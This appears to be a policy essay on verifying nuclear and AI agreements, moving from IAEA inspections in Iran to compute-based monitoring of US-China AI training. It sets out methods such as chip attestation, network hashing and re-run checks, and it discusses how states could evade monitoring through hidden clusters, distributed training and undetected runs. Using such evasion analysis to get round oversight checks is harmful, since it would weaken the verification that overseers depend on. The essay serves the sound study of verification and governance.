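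The agency could in principle have told its board only whether all the uranium was accounted for. That would have protected the location, but governments would have had to take the answer on trust. The United States would hardly have accepted an assurance without details about material for ten bombs, and an accusation without details would have been a poor basis for sanctions. The details that make an inspector's findings more convincing also make inspection dangerous for the inspected state.

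The agency also depends on intelligence from its members, including governments hostile to the country it is inspecting. The nuclear archive that Israel took from Iran helped inspectors ask better questions, but using it also gave Iran a reason to doubt their neutrality. If the agency refused such intelligence, it would be more independent but would probably miss more violations.

Iran would have been open to attack even if the agency had kept everything it learned there secret. The agency's member states have declared that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter, but the agency cannot prevent them. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a neutral inspector can limit what a rival learns from inspection but cannot make the rival's promise not to attack more believable. Israel, which struck first in 2025, had made no such promise because it was not a party to the 2015 nuclear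 deal.

### Fear, bargaining or concealment

Since the attacks, Iran has explained its refusal of normal inspections in terms close to the transparency–security trade-off. It told the agency in February 2026 that such inspections would be "inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations". In November it said that talks on monitoring could not proceed while President Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear sites again. The American military had just offered up to $20 million for information about the nuclear programme's facilities, equipment and staff, according to AFP's *Iran slams US's 'repugnant' USD 20 million reward for nuclear info* (2026). Iran responded by asking the agency to make sure that nobody "disclosed, misused or exploited" the agency's information.

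This fear is reasonable, because inspectors at a bombed plant would find out which equipment had survived, and an attacker needs to know that before deciding whether to strike again. The deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, argued instead that a government cannot bomb inspected sites and then complain about losing access to them (Iran Daily's *Tehran rejects use of IAEA report as ‘tool of political pressure’*). His argument is about fairness and would apply even if inspectors could reveal nothing useful.

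Iran has also used access as a bargaining chip, and was doing so before its plants were bombed. In September 2021, Western governments dropped a planned rebuke after Iran agreed to prolong some monitoring, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*. The Cairo agreement of 2025 covered all declared sites, including the bombed ones. Iran signed it less than three months after the attacks, while European governments were moving to restore UN sanctions. It would not have signed if it had thought inspection intolerably dangerous. After the memorandum of June 2026, Grossi said inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but an Iranian diplomat insisted they could come only after a final deal (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

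Concealment is also possible. Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, and satellite images from early 2026 showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. The agency already had questions about undeclared nuclear material before the attacks. But Grossi said in October 2025 that he saw no sign of "substantive work" at the bombed sites, according to Iran International. This is only mildly reassuring, because satellite images don't show what is happening underground.

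Fear and concealment are especially hard to tell apart because a government hiding uranium from bombers must also hide it from anyone who might reveal its location. Bargaining best explains the timing of Iran's decisions, and fear helps explain why the bombed plants have remained closed throughout, but the evidence does not rule out concealment.

Iran's future behaviour could make its motives clearer. If it mainly fears that inspections would expose it to attack, it should readmit inspectors once the threat credibly recedes, even without sanctions relief. If it is mainly bargaining, it should readmit them in return for sanctions relief, even while the threat continues. If it still refused after the threat had receded and sanctions had been eased, that would suggest concealment.

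Which sites Iran chooses to open would also help show why it restricts inspections. Small research reactors left undamaged by the war hold little that would help an attacker, and Iran has let inspectors into undamaged sites since the first attacks. Keeping inspectors out of such reactors now looks more like a bargaining tactic than a response to fear of attack.

A better test would be to offer Iran a way to account for the uranium without revealing where it is stored. For example, Iran could bring sealed containers to an already known site, where inspectors would weigh them and take samples. If Iran feared only bombing, it would have reason to accept, provided it could move the containers without being followed. If it had diverted some of the material, it would not, because the total would fall short of 440.9 kilograms. But an honest count might also fall short if some of the uranium were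 buried in a collapsed hall. Inspectors could struggle to distinguish that uranium from material Iran had secretly removed, as they did with Iraq's missing weapons.

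## What inspectors of AI training would learn

Inspectors checking an agreement on AI training would have to account for calculations, which leave behind nothing like the uranium that inspectors in Iran could weigh and seal. They would therefore have to study the chips that do the calculations, and the same chips may also serve paying customers, intelligence agencies and armed forces.

Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, described such an agreement in August 2026. Under it, the United States and China would declare in advance every training run that used more than a set amount of computation on certain types of chip, and would let monitors follow it. Both could keep building more powerful AI. The agreement would only stop either from surprising the other with a sudden advance and setting off an expensive emergency effort to catch up.

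National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that they could not secretly alter. A joint secretariat would receive some of these records and compare them with chip inventories. If the two did not match, it could ask for managed access to a site. Daley assumes that both governments want this much warning, which is plausible only if neither expects a small lead in AI to become a lasting monopoly.

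### How developers train a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their day. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists the three main ingredients of these models as data, algorithms and compute (the specialised chips and the calculation done on them).

A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. Chips process a batch of text, compare the model's prediction of each next word with the actual word, and change the weights to make the predictions slightly better. They repeat this for trillions of words. Thousands of chips share the work and constantly exchange results, so developers link them with very fast connections. Developers then train the model on examples of good answers and on tasks such as programming, strengthening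 whatever leads to correct results. Running the finished model for users, called inference, uses much the same chips.

Developers measure the size of a training run by counting arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, the first stage of training takes about six operations per weight for each word. A model with a trillion weights and 20 trillion words of training text would need about $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI through its chips. Four of them cap training runs, with limits ranging from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ operations.

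### What each record would give away

Daley lists five things monitors might want to see. Each would help them check compliance but could also reveal other information to a rival.

| Record | Use in checking compliance | Collateral information |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Shows the largest run a site could complete in a given time | How much compute the state could mobilise in a crisis, and how far it relies on foreign chips |
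| Connections between chips | Show whether the chips could work together on one large run | How the developer designs its clusters, and where the bottlenecks are |
| Utilisation, or how busy the chips are | Shows whether declared work accounts for all the activity | Breakdowns, spare capacity and the pace of a laboratory's experiments |
| Network traffic | Shows whether several sites are sharing one run | Which other sites, including military ones, the cluster works with |
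| The workload, meaning the code, data and settings | Shows whether the chips are doing what the operator declared | The training method itself |

Harack and colleagues point out that it is very hard to tell what kind of work someone is doing on their chips, even with substantial data about how the chips are being used and even when nobody is hiding anything. To be sure that a busy cluster was answering customers' questions and not training a new model, inspectors might have to examine the code and data that the developer most wants to protect.

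Even the total number of operations in a training run can reveal more than the developer intended. If a company declared a run of $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations and a rival learned that the model had a trillion weights, the rival could roughly estimate how much data the company had used, using the rule of thumb that relates operations to weights and data. Daley warns that a series of such totals could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images and information about hiring and publications. The rival could also store the records and analyse them again with better AI, so the inspected state cannot know how much it is revealing.

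Confirming that every chip was in its declared location would be very useful to inspectors. But Harack and colleagues note that a military will not want a rival to know where all its chips are if it considers them crucial to its power. This is a more traditional worry, which Iran's enrichment plants also raised.

Occasional visits would expose less than permanent monitoring but also detect less. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections of data centres as possible today, but says they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. An operator could start and finish a training run between visits. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a cluster through the link between its data centre and the outside world. A full recording of the traffic on that link could contain training data, code and even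 the finished weights, so the monitoring system would have to withhold most of the recording from inspectors.

### Stolen weights and remembered methods

An American inspector who glimpsed a Soviet missile might have learned its dimensions, but the United States would still have had to design and build its own. Someone who copies an AI model's weights, by contrast, has the model itself. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The thief needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than were used to train it, so the theft also saves most of the development cost.

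Inspectors don't need the weights to measure how much compute a run used. They might need them for a stronger check, rerunning part of the training to see whether the result matches the developer's records. The rerun requires the weights from the start of that part, along with the data and code. Inspectors who took copies away would have most of what the agreement was supposed to protect, so the check would have to happen somewhere they could not make copies.

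Training methods may be even harder than model weights to protect from human inspectors. Stealing weights means moving a large file, which guards can look for, but an inspector can remember an idea for making training more efficient. Expelling the inspectors undoes the damage in Coe and Vaynman's model, but it would not do so with AI training, because a state cannot take back copied weights or a method its rival has understood.

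The inspected state would also struggle to confirm afterwards that inspectors had not copied its model's weights. Weights are data, and Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to demonstrate that nobody has copied a set of data. Daley thinks a monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and should let the inspected state check what the monitors collected and kept. As of August 2026, Daley called it "conjecture" whether anyone could do this for frontier AI against a hostile state.

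Harack and colleagues observe that inspections do no further damage if a rival's spies already know everything inspectors might reveal. A developer with poor security therefore has less to lose from inspections than one whose secrets are safe. If companies protect their weights better against hackers and disloyal employees, governments may become more reluctant to allow inspections.

### What a rival can see from outside

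Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. That is enough power for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. The chips would fit in a fairly small building, but they would need cooling towers that few buildings of that size have. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same type of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one researcher's test, software for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed every site below that. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their threshold rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

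Electricity records can help identify a data centre, because it draws power steadily day and night, but some other businesses, such as cryptocurrency mines, use power in much the same way. A foreign government would also need the local utility's cooperation to see the records, unless its spies could steal them.

The supply of chips is easier to follow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is, and the large data centres Epoch AI has identified house only 15 per cent of the total.

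Unilateral monitoring might be enough for a closed deal limiting the size of data centres, just as satellites were enough to count missile silos. Such a limit would also restrict a growing part of the civilian economy. Daley's agreement needs more than unilateral monitoring, because satellite images can't show whether a data centre is training a new model or running an old one. Harack and colleagues reach the same conclusion about rules on AI development in general.

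### How quickly a state could cheat

A state could build a hidden data centre, or it could pass off an undeclared run at a known site as ordinary work. The time it would need depends on the threshold and the number of chips. The following estimates assume that each chip completes $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak rate.

| Chips | $10^{25}$ operations | $10^{26}$ operations | $10^{27}$ operations |
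|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9½ months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 9½ months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9½ months |

A hidden cluster just small enough to escape detection by satellites would need eight years to reach a threshold of $10^{27}$, and by then its model would probably be obsolete. A state that wanted to finish sooner would need a much larger cluster, which would be harder to hide, although Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a hidden site with 100,000 chips. The smaller cluster could reach a threshold of $10^{25}$ in a month.

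A longer run also gives monitors more time to notice it. If they had a one-in-ten chance each week of discovering an undeclared run, they would catch a four-week run about a third of the time and a nine-and-a-half-month run almost always. They would need to catch it before it finished. As Daley points out, discovering a run after the developer has finished and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Shutting down the data centre then would not remove the copies.

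Two technical advances could make cheating easier. If developers found a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute, the threshold would have to fall tenfold to cover it, and anyone cheating would need only a tenth of the time to train it. Developers could also learn to spread one training run across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Ten hidden sites with 1,000 chips each could then do the work of one site with 10,000, without any of them standing out in satellite images.

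### What cheating would gain

Daley's agreement allows any training run that a state declares, so a state that cheated would gain only secrecy. The temptation to cheat is therefore smaller than it would be under a ban, and the agreement should need less transparency to work. But it would also save less money, because both states would keep paying for the AI race and would avoid only the cost of preparing for, or reacting to, a surprise. States would then gain less by complying, so a modest agreement is not necessarily easier to sustain.

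How much a country would gain by secretly training a more capable AI depends on what that AI could do. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even an AI able to match people at most intellectual work would be unlikely to end nuclear deterrence, because it could not reliably find and destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in one strike. This is partly because the attacker could not test the strike beforehand and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons unpredictably. If so, one secret training run would not decide a war between nuclear powers. Karl Mueller replies in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that expected a rival's next model to be decisive would demand near-perfect monitoring even if Fearon was right.

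### Whether AI belongs in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone because they consider its military and civilian uses hard to distinguish and the technology highly integrated. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, they argue that inspectors could not tell military from civilian AI without access to algorithms, training data and plans for using the models. They call proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed because AI, unlike nuclear technology, will be part of almost everything armed forces do.

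This argument is stronger against limits on military AI than against Daley's proposal. A large training run would count towards the threshold whether it was military or commercial, so inspectors would not have to establish its purpose. They would still have to distinguish one large training run from many small ones, and training from inference, which is also difficult but is a narrower technical problem. The problem of integration is harder to avoid, because one cluster may do commercial, intelligence and military work, and an inspector examining one job may learn about the others.

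Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example by marking military systems with a digital watermark or running them on separate hardware. But their plan includes regular audits of military AI systems, which would give inspectors access to the most sensitive ones. The cartel would therefore face the same trade-off unless its members trusted one another much more than the United States and China do.

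In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) agree that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they are more hopeful about preventing superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They expect that only the very largest data centres could train it, which would make such a project easy to distinguish from other AI projects. No economy depends on superintelligence while it remains unbuilt. States could also keep these data centres separate from the computers that run military AI.

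The weakness in this reasoning is that companies also use the largest data centres to train commercial models. Inspectors would see the chips, buildings and methods that would produce a superintelligence, and these are already integrated into the economy, even though the superintelligence itself does not exist yet. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that more efficient training, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder.

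They also argue that inspection would not have to be very good. A race to superintelligence could cause a war, produce an AI that nobody controls, or give a few people overwhelming power at home, so they expect informed governments to prefer mutual restraint even to winning. In their illustrative game, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If the rival holds back with probability $p$, restraint is worth $10p$ on average and racing is worth $2p + (1-p)$, so a state should hold back whenever $p$ is above one in nine.

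That result depends heavily on setting the value of winning alone at 2. A government that valued it at 12 would race even if it were certain its rival was holding back, and only a good chance of being caught and punished would stop it. Katzke and Futerman's optimism therefore rests more on governments fearing superintelligence than on inspectors being able to detect it.

Harack and colleagues make more pessimistic technical assumptions: that developers can train large models across small sites, that algorithms may improve rapidly, and that a treaty may have to cover even secret military and intelligence work. They conclude that nobody could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation if a treaty took effect today, but that about five years of serious effort could make verification possible. They are much less confident about verifying rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

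Harack and colleagues disagree with Vaynman and Volpe mainly about whether engineers can find a way to prove compliance without revealing secrets. Vaynman and Volpe think verification would probably require disclosing algorithms and data, while Harack and colleagues think special hardware could avoid this. If Harack and colleagues are right, AI is in the dead zone partly because of the limits of current inspection tools, and that could change.

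### The leader and the follower

Inspection would hurt the country with the better models more, because it has more valuable methods to lose and its inspectors have fewer to discover. The CIA had the same concern about American atomic research in 1951. In Coe and Vaynman's model, one side's discoveries don't offset the other's, so a trade-off that is severe for the leader alone is enough to prevent an open deal.

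Declarations could also favour the follower, because the leader would reveal when its next advance was likely, while the follower might reveal only a model that the leader could already match. Daley accepts that if a large lead in AI brought a lasting and decisive advantage, the leader would have no reason to give this warning, though the follower might welcome it.

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the American case against any agreement. They argue that China is behind in both models and chips and would gain by slowing everyone else down. They also expect China to cheat while American law holds American companies to the rules. The objection about slowing down applies to a limit on AI development more than to Daley's agreement, which would slow neither country. The objection about cheating applies to both, and is a reason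 to inspect China closely.

China would have secrets to protect too. American inspectors could learn how many advanced chips it had, how many came from abroad and how well its own chips performed. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China chips, manufacturing tools and expertise, and this information would show which restrictions were working. China could therefore reasonably fear inspection even if it had no training methods worth stealing. Its leaders might be most anxious to hide what they lacked, as British ministers were in 1933.

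The United States and China would also start with different knowledge of each other's data centres. Epoch AI found many data centres through building permits and company documents, and a global count that Koopmanschap and Barten use probably misses some in China. The United States would therefore need inspections more than China does, even though American companies might lose more from them. These companies' most valuable knowledge is new, as it was for the biotechnology companies that opposed germ-weapons inspections in 2001.

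### A lead of a few months

The harm from a leak also depends on how long the secret would otherwise have lasted. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the leading closed ones. If the gap were six months, a state that stole a newly released closed model would have it about six months before it could download a similar one for free. It would gain more time by stealing a model that the developer kept secret for a long time before releasing it.

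Vaynman and Volpe assume that no major power will gain a substantial lead over the others, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that companies will continue to announce most breakthroughs. Those assumptions weaken part of their case, because inspectors would find fewer commercial secrets of lasting value. Inspectors could still learn where the armed forces kept their chips and what they used them for.

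Methods may stay useful longer than any one model. An open-weight model shows what its developer achieved but not necessarily how, and a state that learned the leader's methods could use them to train several later models. A six-month lead would also matter more if AI sped up AI research, because the leader could make more progress before the follower caught up.

A state could also cheat by downloading an open-weight model and improving it, which takes much less compute than training one from the beginning and might stay below the threshold. To try to prevent this, one of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare limits further training to $10^{23}$ operations, a tenth of its limit for a new model. By the earlier estimate, 1,000 chips could do $10^{23}$ operations in three days.

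## Checking AI agreements while revealing less

Nuclear scientists have spent decades on the similar problem of proving that an object is a genuine warhead without showing a rival its design. They have built prototypes that work in the laboratory, but no government has yet used one to check a treaty. Researchers are now applying similar ideas to AI. Their proposals would probably protect large secrets, such as a model's weights, better than small ones, such as an idea for training a model more cheaply.

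### Proving that a warhead is genuine

American and Soviet negotiators mostly limited missiles and bombers rather than warheads. Missiles were a reasonable guide to a country's nuclear strength, and inspecting warheads could have exposed their design. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) warn that leaked design information could help other countries or armed groups build better weapons. A state might also lose confidence in its own deterrent if a rival could model its warheads precisely.

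An information barrier would measure the warhead and show the inspector only a yes-or-no answer, but both sides have to trust the device's electronics. The host country, which owns the warhead, worries that the device secretly records the measurement, while the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to approve a fake. Modern chips contain millions of parts too small for X-rays to show, so neither side can be sure what else a chip does.

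*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of a method that avoids recording the secret. The method adapts the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that a claim is true while revealing nothing else. It needs one reference warhead that the inspector accepts as genuine, for example because it came from a deployed missile that the inspector chose.

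A beam of neutrons passes through each warhead and forms bubbles in detectors behind it. Fewer bubbles form where the warhead blocks more neutrons, so the pattern would normally reveal its design. The protocol hides the pattern as follows:

1. The two sides agree how many bubbles each detector should show with nothing in the beam, say 1,200.
2. The host privately works out the warhead's pattern and adds the missing bubbles to the detectors in advance. If the warhead lets through enough neutrons for 700 bubbles at one spot, the host preloads that detector with 500.
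3. The host hands over one preloaded set of detectors for each warhead, including the reference. The inspector decides at random which set to use with which warhead.
4. Both sides watch while the beam passes through each warhead into its detectors.
5. They count the bubbles. Behind a genuine warhead, every detector should show about 1,200.

The inspector learns nothing about the design from this result, because an empty beam would have produced the same number. If a fake let through enough neutrons to make 800 bubbles at the same spot, the detector would show 1,300. Random variation is only about 35 bubbles either way, so the inspector would notice the fake.

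The random choice prevents the host from matching a special set of detectors to a fake. Suppose the host presents one fake alongside the reference and prepares a set of detectors for each. The inspector has an even chance of swapping the sets and exposing the fraud. If the test always detects a mismatch, the host has about a one in a thousand chance of going undetected for ten rounds. Cheating also puts the host's secrets at risk, because mismatched detectors may reveal something about the real design.

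Philippe and colleagues tried this with aluminium and steel cubes in place of warhead parts. When the object matched the reference, the counts varied only as chance would predict. They could easily tell when someone swapped the pattern from left to right, or added or removed a steel cube. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium gave a weaker signal. Chance alone would produce such a signal about 1.3 per cent of the time, so inspectors would need to repeat that test.

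The fast neutrons in this experiment distinguish isotopes poorly, so a host might pass off lower-grade plutonium as weapons-grade if the shape was right. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) used slower neutrons, which each isotope absorbs at particular energies. The host places a filter of secret composition in the beam, and the inspector compares the reference and the candidate through the same filter. Using molybdenum and tungsten in place of plutonium isotopes, Engel and Danagoulian detected the wrong mixture in about five minutes.

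Kowitt and colleagues replaced the digital electronics with about 500 ordinary components, each large enough to X-ray or test individually. Only 15 of them handle the raw signal, and the inspector sees only neutron counts from agreed time windows. The circuit distinguished highly enriched from depleted uranium by a difference six times the measurement uncertainty. To guard against tampering, the inspector could supply several copies of the equipment and let the host take apart all but two. With ten copies, the chance of tampering going unnoticed would be at most one in 45.

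Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tested their circuit on plutonium, on realistic warhead shapes, or on fakes made of the right material in the wrong shape. Every check of this kind also depends on the reference warhead being genuine, as *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out. Inspectors can compare one warhead with another of the same design, but AI has no such reference object because each new training run is different. A run may also be over before inspectors arrive.

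### Four ways to check AI training

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that arms control has relied on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. Nobody can yet measure in a comparable way whether an AI system will cause harm, which is one reason to count the calculations used to train it instead. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) use limits on training compute as a substitute for what they would prefer, such as international approval of the evidence that a system is safe.

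Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspectors' job into four questions. Did the declared work happen as the operator described? Did it follow the rules? Were the known data centres also used for undeclared work? Are there hidden data centres? Inspectors can't answer all four with any single method in the table.

| Method | What the inspector learns | What stays hidden | Hardware to trust | Readiness |
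|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | How many chips there are, and where | What the chips are doing | None for a count by hand; the chips and timing servers for remote checks | Hand counts possible now; remote checks new, but feasible with existing technology |
| Attestation by the chip | Which software the chip ran | Weights, data and code, if the chip is secure | The chip, and so whoever designed and made it | Basic versions common; not yet secure enough against a hostile state |
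| Devices on the network | Fingerprints of the data entering and leaving | The data itself | In one design, no processor that both sides must trust | A detailed design, not yet built |
| Re-running samples | Whether a sample matches the operator's records | Weights, data and code | The computers in a joint facility | Needs the facility and more research |

### Counting and locating chips

Inspectors could count the chips in a building and compare their serial numbers with the manufacturers' records. This requires little trust in anyone's electronics, but the inspectors must be allowed inside.

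Chips could also prove their location remotely by answering a signal from a trusted server. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds cannot be more than 200 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method "Not Invasive" and suggests that export controls could be a trial for later international agreements. The rating makes sense for exports, because the seller usually knows where the chips are supposed to go, but an army that keeps the location of its chips secret would consider the method invasive.

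### Chips that report on themselves

A chip can record which software it has loaded and sign the record with a secret key stored inside it. Baker and colleagues think this method, called attestation, could eventually leave less room for error than any other. But it works only if nobody has sabotaged the chip's design or manufacture, and a software update cannot repair such sabotage. China would have to trust chips designed in the United States, and the United States would have to trust the Chinese chips in Chinese data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites a survey that found no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture sufficient against a highly capable adversary.

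*Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that even when a chip works correctly, attestation shows that particular code ran but does not show whether the code kept the right information secret. The existing technology is also designed for the simpler task of protecting one customer from the owner of the data centre. Two rivals can share a protected chip if they agree on public code for it to run. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), this does not work when the developer's software and the inspector's test are both secret.

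Zero-knowledge proofs might one day remove the need to trust the chip, because they can show that a computer performed a calculation correctly, regardless of who made it. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *zkAgent*, produced such a proof for a session with an AI coding assistant in 99.74 seconds and checked it in 0.28 seconds. But this proof was about running a model. Training a frontier model takes vastly more calculation, so the result does not show that anyone could prove a whole training run this way.

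### Watching the wires

A separate device could instead monitor the data entering and leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes turning this traffic into hashes, short codes that change if the data changes but do not reveal it. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. The inspector can later choose a hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, where computers check it without showing it to the inspector.

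With this design, the two sides do not need to find a chip they both trust. A simple optical part with no electronics copies the signal going to the inspector, so the operator can confirm that the signal contains only correct hashes. The inspector can check a random sample of records instead of all of them. If one record in a thousand were false, a sample of 3,200 would include at least one false record 96 per cent of the time, however large the total.

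The device would make it hard to get the results of undeclared work out of the building, provided that guards or sensors ensured there was no other way out, but it would not directly stop an operator from doing the work. It is mainly intended for data centres that answer customers' questions. Checking a training run would probably require additional devices on the connections between chips, and Baker and colleagues list analysing that traffic as an unsolved problem.

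Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. The designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and its parts to be relatively cheap. They intend the system to work in existing data centres with 100,000 chips or more.

### Re-running part of the work

Harack and colleagues suggest combining special-purpose monitoring hardware with a data centre that both sides have verified. The inspector would pick a short stretch of the training at random, and the data centre would re-run it and report only whether the result matched the operator's records. This would keep the weights, data and code hidden from the inspector.

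The inspector would still need to know that the records were complete. Baker and colleagues propose using power meters and other sensors to estimate how much work the chips did in total, then checking whether the declared work adds up to that amount. Engineers would have to predict accurately how much power each kind of job should use.

A joint facility is a large information barrier, the kind of arrangement warhead researchers have been trying to avoid. They can build their device from 500 simple parts because counting neutrons is simple, but repeating even a few minutes of AI training takes advanced chips. The network device is closer to the warhead researchers' approach because it lets the operator check everything that leaves.

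Re-running also has to be extremely reliable. Chips working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. If one honest record in a thousand failed to match for a technical reason, a check of 3,200 records would raise at least one false alarm 96 per cent of the time. The same check would catch an operator who had falsified one record in a thousand equally often.

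*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by Cankaya, describes a system of this general kind and asks experts to point out its flaws. Another version of the draft, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, discusses false alarms. If a cheat can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, the system will not deter cheating, but if the inspector treats every fault as a violation, the agreement will collapse. The draft recommends that both sides agree in advance on a series of investigations, each requiring more disclosure than the last. Frequent technical faults would therefore expose an honest operator's secrets as well as waste time.

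### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues expect states to use more than one method. They describe six layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement on its own. Three use technology: security features in the chips, devices that monitor the network, and sensors such as power meters. The others rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

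Governments could start using the layers that rely on people soonest, because these have precedents and need no new technology. But nobody knows how well they would work against a state whose employees were loyal or frightened. They could also reveal secrets that no device can filter out, because an engineer who knows about a hidden training run probably knows how the developer trains its models. Baker and colleagues therefore want whistleblowers to report privately and only on a narrow range of subjects.

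The layers that use technology need more work. After interviewing 18 experts, Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified. But they expect states could get around these layers until engineers make substantial progress and other teams have tried to break what the engineers build.

Six layers of verification would make cheating harder to hide, since a cheat would have to defeat all of them, but each layer would also give a rival a chance to learn something besides whether the other side is complying. In Coe and Vaynman's model, adding a layer helps only if it improves detection enough to justify what it exposes. Using two methods that catch the same kind of cheating but reveal different secrets could therefore be worse than using one.

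According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Baker has argued elsewhere that preparation could make AI verification no harder than the problems nuclear arms control successfully managed. However, negotiators managed some of those problems by avoiding them, counting missiles but mostly not verifying warheads. The equivalent for AI would be to count chips or data centres without checking what the chips do.

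### When small answers add up

A single yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but inspectors would ask many questions over the years. Engel and Danagoulian faced the same problem in their work on verifying warheads. They had to rotate their objects to detect a fake with the wrong shape, but an inspector could have combined the readings from different angles to work out the real shape. They therefore used a new secret filter for each angle, so every measurement added another unknown.

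Accurate answers can still give away too much. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses exchanges in which one AI system questions another that has something to hide. Under certain conditions, the questioner performs nearly as well as an honest one while the other system discloses more and more. Breaking off the exchange can also reveal information.

One reply is to limit the number of questions an inspector can ask. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI auditor examines private code inside a protected part of a computer and answers the inspector's questions about it. The paper proves that limiting the questions keeps the leak to about 80 bits per session, the equivalent of 80 yes-or-no answers. At that rate, an inspector would need 200 billion sessions to extract two terabytes of model weights.

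The same limit protects ideas much less. A rival that already suspects how a laboratory improved its training might need only one bit to confirm the suspicion, and could use the other 79 to ask about the details. Restricting which questions inspectors may ask would therefore matter more than restricting how many they may ask.

*Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* warns that the timing of computing jobs can also expose a research strategy. An operator could hide that timing by sending reports on a fixed schedule, but could not delay them for long if the agreement is meant to provide early warning.

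### Better monitoring and better spying

Another difficulty is that new technology can improve both monitoring and spying, as Vaynman's 2021 article *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* puts it in its title. Technology can make inspections less intrusive, for example by replacing some visits with satellites and software. Daley accepts this but calls it "only half of the ledger". Software that can detect an undeclared training run from routine records may also reveal when a laboratory will finish its next model.

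Better analysis can also make agreement easier. Inspection becomes safer if software improves faster at finding violations than at finding secrets. Better analysis of satellite images and public records could make some inspections unnecessary. It would also improve spying, but a rival can analyse those sources with or without an agreement.

The danger is greatest for detailed records that exist only because of the agreement. A promise to delete them would be as hard to check as a promise not to copy a model's weights. Giving inspectors hashes is safer because it avoids handing over the records themselves.

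### Filterability

Daley's answer to both problems is to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, in a way the inspected state can check. Daley calls this requirement "filterability". A promise by inspectors to ignore what they don't need would not meet it. Daley takes the idea partly from Vaynman, who wrote that control over collected information must be demonstrable.

The network device meets much of this standard, because the operator can see every signal sent to the inspector. Attestation meets it only if the chip has no hidden functions. Human inspectors meet it least, because nobody can check what they remember.

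*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, takes almost the opposite approach. Its technical body would give the United States and China unfiltered access to everything it received or produced, including monitoring data and inspection results. Each government could then judge compliance for itself, which would help if it did not trust the technical body. But each would also receive whatever the inspectors had learned about the other. The drafters may accept this because they fear superintelligence more than espionage. Governments that disagreed would probably want a filter.

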